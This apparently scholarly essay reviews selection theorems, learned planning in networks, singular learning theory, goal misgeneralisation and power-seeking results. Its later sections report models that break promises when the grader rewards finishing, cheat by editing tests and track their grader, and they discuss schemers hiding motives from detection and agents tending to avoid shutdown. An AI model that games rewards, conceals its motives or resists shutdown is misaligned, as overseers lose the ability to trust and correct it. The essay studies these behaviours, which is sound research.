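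Taufeeque and colleagues regard this network as proof that learned optimisers of the kind Hubinger described exist. It is less clear whether the network has agent-like structure in Wentworth's sense. It can handle many layouts of boxes and targets, but they are all versions of one goal. Its partial model of how things move is built into the connections that extend the plan, and the channels that hold the plan also seem to record how promising each path is. So the network has something like a model, a search and a measure of value, but they are mixed together, much as they are in Flint's algorithm.

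The network's design also helped. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it repeats its calculations several times before each move, which suits an algorithm that extends paths square by square. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network with a different design too, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in chess

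Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program for searching through moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network choosing moves without the search program. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered version of the board and copied the network's activity at one square from the altered board into its calculation for the original.

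The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Copying the activity there, in one of the middle layers, typically reduced the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify the second move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one line of play.

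Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban player that selection for winning produces planning. Leela's network, unlike the Sokoban player, was trained to match the moves that the engine's outside search explored most. A search process was therefore already part of its history, as in Garrabrant's answer about lookup tables.

A network may also contain look-ahead that does not determine its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally on these puzzles, but the late layers shifted the output towards safer moves, often away from a winning sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safer moves,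 it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. An observer who found the look-ahead and assumed that it controlled the output would have incorrectly predicted that the network would play the right move.

### Do language models plan or look things up?

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that language models have become very capable without much agent-like structure. It describes a model as a vast collection of short computations that can pass results to one another. The post reports that models stuck on a problem often try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to form a better one. It also reports that when models misbehaved, they seemed to be taking an opportunity rather than following a larger plan.

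Such a model would be like the program with the ten-row table, on an enormous scale. It wouldn't be a lookup table in Harwood's sense, since it can respond to far more texts than it could store. The author admits that this picture doesn't yet account for models that write out long chains of reasoning, which can link many short computations. One commenter made the same point about people, whose thoughts may each come from crude mechanisms but achieve a lot in combination. Others replied to the claim that a model can pass only about ten bits, a single word or part of one, from each step to the next, pointing out that later steps can also use the internal results of earlier ones.

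A language model's written reasoning can resemble a search even when the model doesn't choose its action by searching. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) analysed what language models wrote while choosing moves in a board game. The text had the form of a search tree, with branches for possible moves and their consequences. But the best explanation of the models' choices was that they picked the first move with the highest value and made little use of the deeper branches. When the researchers deleted the concluding paragraphs and ran the models again, the move changed in at most 2.1% of turns.

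*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined the internal activity of a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, and copied the model's late-layer activity from one board of each pair to the other. In 66 pairs the model then chose the best move for the board the activity came from, compared with 10 when they copied nothing and 12 when they copied from an unrelated board. Copying activity from the earlier layers they tested had no effect. This locates where the model turns a board into a move, but a model that applied a simple rule to each board could give the same result.

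## Do evolution and gradient descent meet the theorems' assumptions?

The planning experiments show what training produced in particular networks. A selection theorem could predict what training or evolution will produce, but only where the process meets the theorem's assumptions. In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi analysed how people prove and apply selection theorems, and listed ways in which each step can go wrong. For a real process, his list comes down to four questions:

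- Can the process reach the design that the theorem favours?
- Is the pressure strong enough to pick that design out?
- Does the process select for the objective that the theorem assumes?
- Do its tests cover the cases that the theorem relies on?

Shimi expected any selection process to find some ad hoc designs that perform well. A structural theorem can therefore show only that most selected designs will have the structure, and a critic can challenge it by showing that designs without the structure are easier to find.

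It is easy to assume the wrong objective. A biologist who thought selection maximises the average number of offspring wouldn't expect the hedging that Brennan and Lo predict. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), designers may want a content recommender to benefit its users but score it by how long people stay on the platform, and content that leaves them angry or anxious can score well.

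Levine also imagines a tool for proving inequalities that passes its tests on unseen problems because those problems reuse the forms and substitutions in its training examples. A theorem that assumes low regret on varied tasks doesn't apply to this tool, however high its score.

### When chance outweighs selection

Most useful mutations disappear, because their first few carriers happen to leave no offspring. Biologists call such random changes in how common a gene variant is genetic drift. In 1962 Motoo Kimura worked out the probability that a new mutation eventually spreads to the whole population, which is known as fixation. Take an idealised population of $N$ individuals, each with two copies of every gene, and suppose each copy of the mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction $s$. The probability of fixation is then

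$$\frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-4Ns}}.$$

A mutation with no effect on fitness has probability $1/(2N)$ of spreading to the whole population, since each of the $2N$ copies of the gene is equally likely to be the one that takes over.

| Population | No effect | 0.1% advantage | 0.1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.61% | 0.41% |
| 100,000 | 0.0005% | 0.20% | Practically zero |

In the population of 100, the advantage makes fixation only about 1.2 times as likely as for a mutation with no effect. In the population of 100,000, it makes fixation about 400 times as likely, although 499 out of 500 such mutations still disappear. Selection has little influence when $4Ns$ is well below 1, so in the smaller population it hardly acts on advantages much below 0.25%. The population size that matters here is usually smaller than the headcount, for instance because a few males father most of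 the young.

The coherence theorems assume that any sure loss, however small, is a reason to reject a strategy. But evolution in a small population can't remove a habit that reduces an organism's number of offspring by one in ten thousand.

Drift can also make a design easier to reach. Suppose a better design needs two mutations, and the first lowers fitness by 0.1% until the second arrives. In the population of 100, the first mutation is about 0.8 times as likely to spread through the population as a neutral one, and the second can then follow. In the population of 100,000, the first will practically never spread alone, so the second would have to arise in one of its few carriers before they die out. Selection is therefore more precise in a larger population, but the population may be less able to pass through a slightly worse stage.

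### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Gradient descent has no population, so it needs a different theory. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes which solutions a Bayesian learner favours. Such a learner starts with a probability for every setting of a network's parameters and revises these probabilities as data arrive.

Suppose a solution has an average loss of $L$ per example. After $n$ examples, the learner still gives substantial weight to nearby parameter settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of $L$. The volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the solution's local learning coefficient. For example, if the loss near a solution is $w^2$, the region has a width of $2/\sqrt{n}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the width is $2/n^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. A lower coefficient therefore means a broader optimum,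 and the theory also counts solutions with lower coefficients as simpler.

The total probability near the solution is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the free energy,

$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

and the learner favours the solution for which this is lowest. The table compares an accurate but complex solution with a simpler one that makes some errors.

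| Examples $n$ | Loss 0, $\lambda = 50$ | Loss 0.05, $\lambda = 20$ | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 345 | 188 | Simple |
| 5,000 | 426 | 420 | Simple |
| 5,500 | 431 | 447 | Accurate |
| 100,000 | 576 | 5,230 | Accurate |

Each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If we ignore the smaller terms in the formula, the odds are about 250 to 1 for the simple solution at 5,000 examples, and more than ten million to 1 against it at 5,500. The smaller terms matter less when the switch happens at a large $n$, so *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) places more confidence in predictions of late switches.

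When two solutions have the same loss, training favours the one with the lower coefficient. *Patterning* (2026) describes the coefficient as determining which of several equally accurate algorithms the learner favours. A structural theorem needs this kind of extra pressure. It also supports Wentworth's intuition about broad optima better than his second-derivative argument did, but it doesn't establish what structure the broadest solutions have.

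### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

A Bayesian learner considers every setting of the parameters at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies an idealised form of gradient descent with random noise added to each small step. Among equally good solutions, the noise pulls the network towards regions with more free directions, and the pull grows without limit near them. A Bayesian learner prefers the same regions, but the noise in ordinary training comes from random sampling of the data and need not have the same effect.

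Gradient descent without noise can also get stuck at a poor solution, which a Bayesian learner can't. The theory in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) agreed with networks trained by Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, partly because the researchers had filtered out the runs that got stuck. The agreement is therefore evidence about successful runs, but not about how often training succeeds.

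*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the theory more modestly. It treats the neighbourhood of a network's current parameters as a small Bayesian model, with a term that keeps the analysis close to those parameters. This makes it possible to measure the complexity of the solution training reached without assuming that training had to reach it.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to agents that learn from reward, replacing loss with regret. They predicted that training would move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. To test this, they trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the others.

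The agent first learned to move up and left at random. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change its regret fell sharply and its estimated learning coefficient rose. The theory predicted this, but Elliott and colleagues call the general link to gradient descent conjectural. If training had stopped at the second stage, the agent would have done well whenever the cheese was in the corner, but a theorem that assumes low regret everywhere wouldn't have applied to it.

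### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even perfect performance on every possible input does not determine a network's internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One can also plot each internal unit's activity as a picture.

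One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where users chose their favourites from 15 pictures at a time and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to copy the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

Inside the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and different units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's internal patterns are a patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull wink or open its mouth, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation "unified" and "factored", because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent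 features apart. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled".

This doesn't show that evolution organises networks better than gradient descent does. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were significantly more bloated than the originals. Picbreeder's users found the skull without aiming for it. Symmetry appeared first among its ancestors, then something like a face, and the skull inherited both. Because the users chose among mutated offspring, a network whose mutations produced interesting pictures had an advantage. Copying a finished skull doesn't reward this, so the two networks were selected under different pressures even though they give the same output.

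In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues asked whether gradient descent could reach the organised solution. They kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, gave it new random weights and retrained it. Some units became symmetrical, but training never reached the original solution, even though the wiring allowed it. They had more success when they started with a dense network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer features. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not produce clearer features. The organisation was also best at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture.

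Researchers can also change what training rewards. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained an auxiliary network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity. They rewarded the main network both for accuracy and for having activity that was easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns than an ordinary one, and its output was nearly the same.

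They also trained transformers on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. In one ordinary run, a transformer learned its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it hadn't seen. Researchers call this delay grokking. The reward for compressibility reduced the typical number of steps needed to solve unseen problems about twelvefold, even though both versions already had a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent can therefore reach a general solution much faster than it usually does, but accuracy on the training problems provides too little pressure towards one.

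Differences in internal organisation can affect what a network learns next. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built networks by hand to compute the absolute value $|x|$, with one weight controlling the slope on both sides of zero. They compared these with ordinary trained networks that fit the same function. They repeatedly retrained each network to a different slope and back, using only positive numbers, and measured its errors on negative ones. The hand-built networks forgot much less, as did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with images, though a large enough jump in slope could still break the shared structure. Selection for learning new tasks without losing old ones could therefore distinguish between such networks even when they perform equally well at one moment.

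### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also predict accurately without learning the underlying laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then asked whether it had learned a world model, which they defined more narrowly than the ability to predict what comes next. For orbits, the world model consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine the motion in Newton's theory.

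Vafa and colleagues tested the model by retraining it on small new data sets and seeing how it extrapolated. If it relies on Newton's variables, it should give the same answer for two orbits when those variables match. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also retrained it to predict gravitational force, then used software to find a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, three of which left out distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true variables.

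They found something similar with the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They retrained models on boards with random yes-or-no labels to see whether sequences that led to the same board got the same answer. A transformer that had learned to predict legal moves gave matching answers 70% of the time, and an untrained one 71%. The trained models tended to give different boards the same answer when those boards had the same legal next moves.

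These findings are consistent with the theorems that recover transition probabilities from capable agents. The orbit predictor had the information it needed to predict where a planet would go next, and its training did not reward it for learning the force. Similarly, we would expect a model trained on legal moves to merge Othello boards that have the same legal moves. But the findings are a reason not to assume that a successful predictor has found the compact law behind its data.

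Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the model's design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of positions was poor. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. On simplified orbits of one planet, the transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

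To get Newton's version, they shortened the stretch of the orbit that the transformer could see. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet's position $\vec r$ and acceleration $\vec a$ satisfy

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a(t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

A transformer that sees only the most recent positions can't fit an ellipse to a long history, so it has to calculate the acceleration. Liu and colleagues found representations of force inside such a transformer. Limiting how many positions it could see ruled out an alternative solution, much as making the agent walk down the centre line did in the corridor. A theorem about what predictors must represent would need to specify this kind of limit as well as the task.

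### Evidence that training finds the parts

The strongest evidence against a general tendency towards tangled networks comes from Shai and colleagues, whose transformers represented beliefs about five independent processes separately. Larger networks with ample capacity to represent a single joint belief gave similar results, so limited capacity didn't force the separation. When the processes were linked, the networks learned the links only gradually, as continued training penalised the errors from ignoring them.

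Differences in training data could reconcile these results with the skull. A transformer that sees many sequences can benefit from the same separation repeatedly, while a network that draws one skull can learn the skull's two sides independently without losing accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on trillions of skulls might represent their symmetry, but they hadn't tested this. The two groups also measured different things. Shai and colleagues looked for separate directions in a network's activity, and finding them doesn't imply that changing one weight would have a tidy effect.

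Probe results should be compared with those from untrained networks. In the experiments by Ehrlich and colleagues with two interacting agents, a linear probe recovered beliefs about both agents with an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 before any training, and at least 0.998 after it. The score before training came from the inputs and the random initial weights, so a score that high isn't by itself evidence of learning. Their experiments that replaced one belief with another are better evidence, because the replacement changed the network's predictions. Vafa and colleagues add that when a probe can read several variables from a network, it can't show which ones the network uses.

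### Theorems and interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, have to redo much of their work when a new type of network appears. In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (2022), Wentworth suggested that selection theorems could help them apply their findings to other networks. If researchers found a circuit in one network that detects a pattern, they would use a theorem "in reverse" to identify the feature of the data that selected for the circuit. They would then use the theorem forwards to predict where a different network trained on similar data will represent the same feature.

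One commenter proposed a shortcut of showing both networks the same images and matching the units that respond alike. Wentworth replied that a network may store the information in directions that run across many units instead of in single units. Another commenter objected that the reverse step requires a way to describe the structure of the environment, which is the hard part. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he had started with abstraction. He also acknowledged that the theorems were still missing.

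Inferring the selection pressure from a structure also takes more than an ordinary selection theorem. Proving that some environment produces a structure doesn't rule out other causes. For example, evolving networks become modular under a penalty on connections and, in some experiments, under changing goals, so modularity alone doesn't show which pressure produced it.

Experiments can help the theorists in return. Wentworth proposed finding a structure in a network and testing how sensitive that structure is to features of the environment. Liu and colleagues did something close to this when they varied how much of an orbit the transformer could use. If a network lacks the structure that a validly proved theorem predicts, its training must have broken one of the theorem's assumptions, and researchers can look for which one.

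The two skull networks are a reason for caution about the forward step. They have the same layout and produce the same picture, yet the weight that opens the evolved skull's mouth has no counterpart in the trained network. A theorem that predicts whether a structure will reappear would have to account for how each network came to produce the skull.

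## What can selection tell us about an AI system's goals?

Two agents can behave identically throughout training and still pursue different goals afterwards. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described what became the standard example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent outside its training competently pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend.

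Running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward while the coin stays at the end, so no pass mark on that reward can separate them. If the designers moved the coin in one level out of fifty, an agent that always ran right would have an average regret of only 0.02. *Behavior versus structure* points out that an agent's behaviour outside its training depends on its internal structure.

### Goals about what the agent represents

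An agent can seek coins only if something in it distinguishes coins from everything else. Wentworth conjectures that evolved agents' goals are defined over variables in their own world models, and in particular over natural abstractions. For example, a parent wants a child to be happy, but never observes that happiness directly and estimates it from smiles and school reports.

The coherence theorems don't show this, because their utilities range only over outcomes that the agent can bet on. An observer can use the prices of options on a company's shares to work out an implied probability for each future share price. But nobody could settle a bet on exactly how happy a child is, so no pattern of trades would reveal how much a parent values each degree of their child's happiness. One reader objected that we can still model the parent as choosing between lotteries over such states. Wentworth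 replied that the probabilities in those lotteries would have to come from outside the theorems.

Wentworth expected the conjecture to be provable but didn't have a proof. If he is right, results about which variables an agent must represent also limit which goals it can have. They don't determine a single goal, since the game-playing agent could have represented both the coin and the direction. A capable language model may also represent the process that scores its work, so its goal could concern that process instead.

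### How training selects a motivation

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to predict which motivations training will produce. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from a non-profit that works on AI safety, restates the model as a causal graph. Simplified, the graph is a chain:

$$\text{action} \to \text{reward} \to \text{reinforcement} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{later consequences}$$

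A motivation leads the system to act in certain ways. If those actions earn high reward, training reinforces whatever produced them, and the motivation has more influence on what the system does once people put it to use. Training therefore acts on a motivation only through the behaviour it causes. The model describes three families of motivation that can cause the best-rewarded behaviour:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
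- *Schemers* want something that influence in deployment would bring about, such as long-term power, and seek reward as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower drives that together happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour.

Suppose a company trains coding assistants by running tests on their programs. One assistant's goal is for its programs to pass. Another's is to be deployed so that it can carry out plans of its own. A third has a preference for tidy code and a habit of rereading the task. If all three pass the same tests, selecting on test results doesn't favour any of them, so which one the company gets depends on how likely training was to produce each.

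A little arithmetic shows how behaviour and prior probability combine. Suppose a model thinks about how its work will be graded in 1% of its attempts. These attempts succeed 90% of the time and the rest 60%. In an idealised process, each round of training multiplies the odds of the habit by the ratio of the success rates, 1.5, just as returns shifted wealth between traders. After 20 rounds, the model thinks about the grader in 97% of its attempts. If the habit had started in one attempt in a million, it would take 35 rounds to reach a majority. If both kinds of attempt succeeded equally often, the odds would never change. (In real training the other attempts improve too, which shrinks the advantage.)

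Redwood Research uses "implicit priors" to mean whatever makes one motivation more likely than another when both produce equally fit behaviour. Simplicity may be one such factor. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies everywhere, so training can reinforce it in many situations. But a schemer also needs the reasoning that connects its long-term goal to reward, and must be ready to stop seeking reward if that no longer serves the goal. Training may never exercise this reasoning, in which case it could gradually disappear and leave a fitness-seeker.

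The essay also discusses what happens when developers select against motivations that they can detect. In an "honest test", they would offer a system real control over its own training inside a sealed environment. If it believed the offer, a system that wanted only reward would set its reward to the maximum, revealing its motivation. A system that wanted to be deployed would decline, because accepting might lead the developers to replace it. Repeatedly removing the systems that fail could therefore leave those whose motivations are hardest to detect.

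The model has limits, most of which the essay states. The three families aren't exhaustive, and real motivations will probably be mixtures. Training may not select strongly enough to reach the fittest behaviour, or may never produce the motivation that would lead to it. It is also unclear what a reward-seeking system would do in deployment, where there may be no reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

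Designers can expose the agent that runs right by moving the coin. That remedy may not work against a system that seeks reward, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out. Whatever situations the designers add to training, a system that correctly predicts the grader's verdict will score well in them. (The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work.)

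Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader favours single quotation marks in code and the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, favours double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both marks work equally well, so a difference between the copies indicates whose preference the model follows. The documents have to give the two parties opposing preferences because models tend to assume that the parties agree. In an early trial, a model trained to please the leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

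To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but on three of the four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then tested the hypothesis that training by reward makes a model more sensitive to its grader. They took four successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained 36 versions of each. The versions covered three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, the leadership and EU law. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against each of the others, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little.

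Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. In each case, the leadership described in the documents had the opposite preference to the grader.

| Snapshot | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
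|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended more than the early one's on what it thought the grader would reward. When it believed that honesty would be rewarded, it kept its promise more often than the early snapshot did. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

The researchers also expected the method to produce larger differences in models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests for their code. Outside researchers supplied two such models. For one feature of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

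From 2022 onwards, several writers used the selection view to predict the direction of these results. They argued that training by reward would favour systems that track whatever gives the reward, but they didn't predict how large the effect would be. The prediction was also no longer blind by the time of the experiment, because researchers had already found that models from the same o3 run reasoned about their graders more as training went on. The trend comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs.

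Højmark and colleagues summarise evidence from Anthropic, whose researchers found that Claude Fable 5 represented the grader internally. When the researchers steered the model against that representation, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This supports the selection argument's premise that representing the grader helped the model earn reward.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

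Even if selection leaves many goals possible, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that many of them favour the same actions. Suppose an agent can go left, to a single final state, or right, where it can choose between two others. If the rewards in the three final states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3. With $n$ final states on the right instead of two, the probability is $n/(n+1)$.

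Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an agent can achieve from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, the state on the left is worth 6 on average, while the better of the two on the right is worth 8. Going right therefore seeks power, and it is also usually optimal. However, the paper includes another environment in which seeking power is a detour, and so suboptimal, for most reward functions.

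The theorems don't require rewards to be drawn independently. "Most reward functions" means most of the ways to rearrange any given reward function's rewards among the states. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, for example, there are six arrangements, and four of them put the 10 in one of the two states on the right. The theorems imply that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids ending up in any one particular final state. Shutdown is typically a single final state with many alternatives, so these agents tend to avoid it.

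These results are about optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. It covers any decision procedure whose settings, such as the rewards it receives, can be rearranged. Suppose each setting that leads the procedure to choose an outcome in set $A$ can be rearranged into $n$ different settings that lead it to choose one in set $B$, and no two of the original settings share a rearrangement. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$.

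For example, suppose that going left in Pac-Man gets the player killed by a ghost, while going right leads to an apple and a cherry. If dying has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the apple's or the cherry's makes the player go right, so at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death. But the theorem also covers a program that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. This program survives at five of the six settings without wanting anything. The theorem is about how many settings lead to survival, and doesn't imply that the procedure has a drive to survive.

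Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be easier to retarget. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the older algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever reward it gets for the items it collects. An algorithm that can explore further will stay in the first room to get a key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to look for a sword if swords are worth more. More capable training can therefore satisfy more of the theorem's conditions.

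### Are trained goals like random ones?

One objection is that designers don't pick rewards at random. A designer may deliberately reward shutdown on request, but the theorem treats that reward function as just one arrangement among many. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that avoids harmful power-seeking. Training also may not produce an agent that pursues its reward at all, as in the coin example.

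Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept that training shapes an agent's goals. They consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and argue that under some assumptions the incentive to seek power is still likely in new situations. For instance, if training had settled every reward except those in the toy example's three final states, two-thirds of the remaining arrangements would still favour going right. This reply assumes that training is roughly equally likely to produce each of the remaining arrangements.

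Philosophers have asked how much the theorems contribute to arguments about AI risk. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis, which neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important truth in the thesis, but concludes that it is more likely to predict what AI systems do if they have opportunities for near-absolute power. Similarly, in the toy calculation, an action that keeps 99 of 100 final states open is optimal for 99% of random rewards, compared with 67% for one that keeps two of three open.

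Whether trained goals resemble random ones is partly an empirical question. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve had one goal throughout, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or one of two shapes that the agents had never seen.

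A model that gives each object a score, and predicts that the agent will favour the higher-scoring object, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairings held back for testing. The agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so this consistency didn't arise in the way the coherence argument describes, through training removing agents with inconsistent choices. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second.

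Brown and Young built a simple model of how such preferences form. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal changes these as little as possible while bringing the goal up to a target value $T$. If every feature is equally easy to learn, the feature values $w$ become

$$w' = w + \frac{T - \phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

where $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. Suppose $T = 2$ and the agent trains first on a red cross, then on a red diamond.

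| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After the red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The agent ends up preferring its old goal to the one it has just learned. Redness already supplied half the value the agent needed in the second stage, so it learned to value diamonds only half as much as it would have if trained from scratch. In the real agents too, when two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than usual.

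The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. The researchers fitted it to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. This is a stronger test than predicting only a direction, but using the model requires knowing the agent's training history and which features its network learns most easily. A version that used only the last stage of training did worse, although one that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model. The experiment used one type of network and one training run for each sequence of goals, and none of its mazes gave agents a chance to gain power or avoid shutdown.
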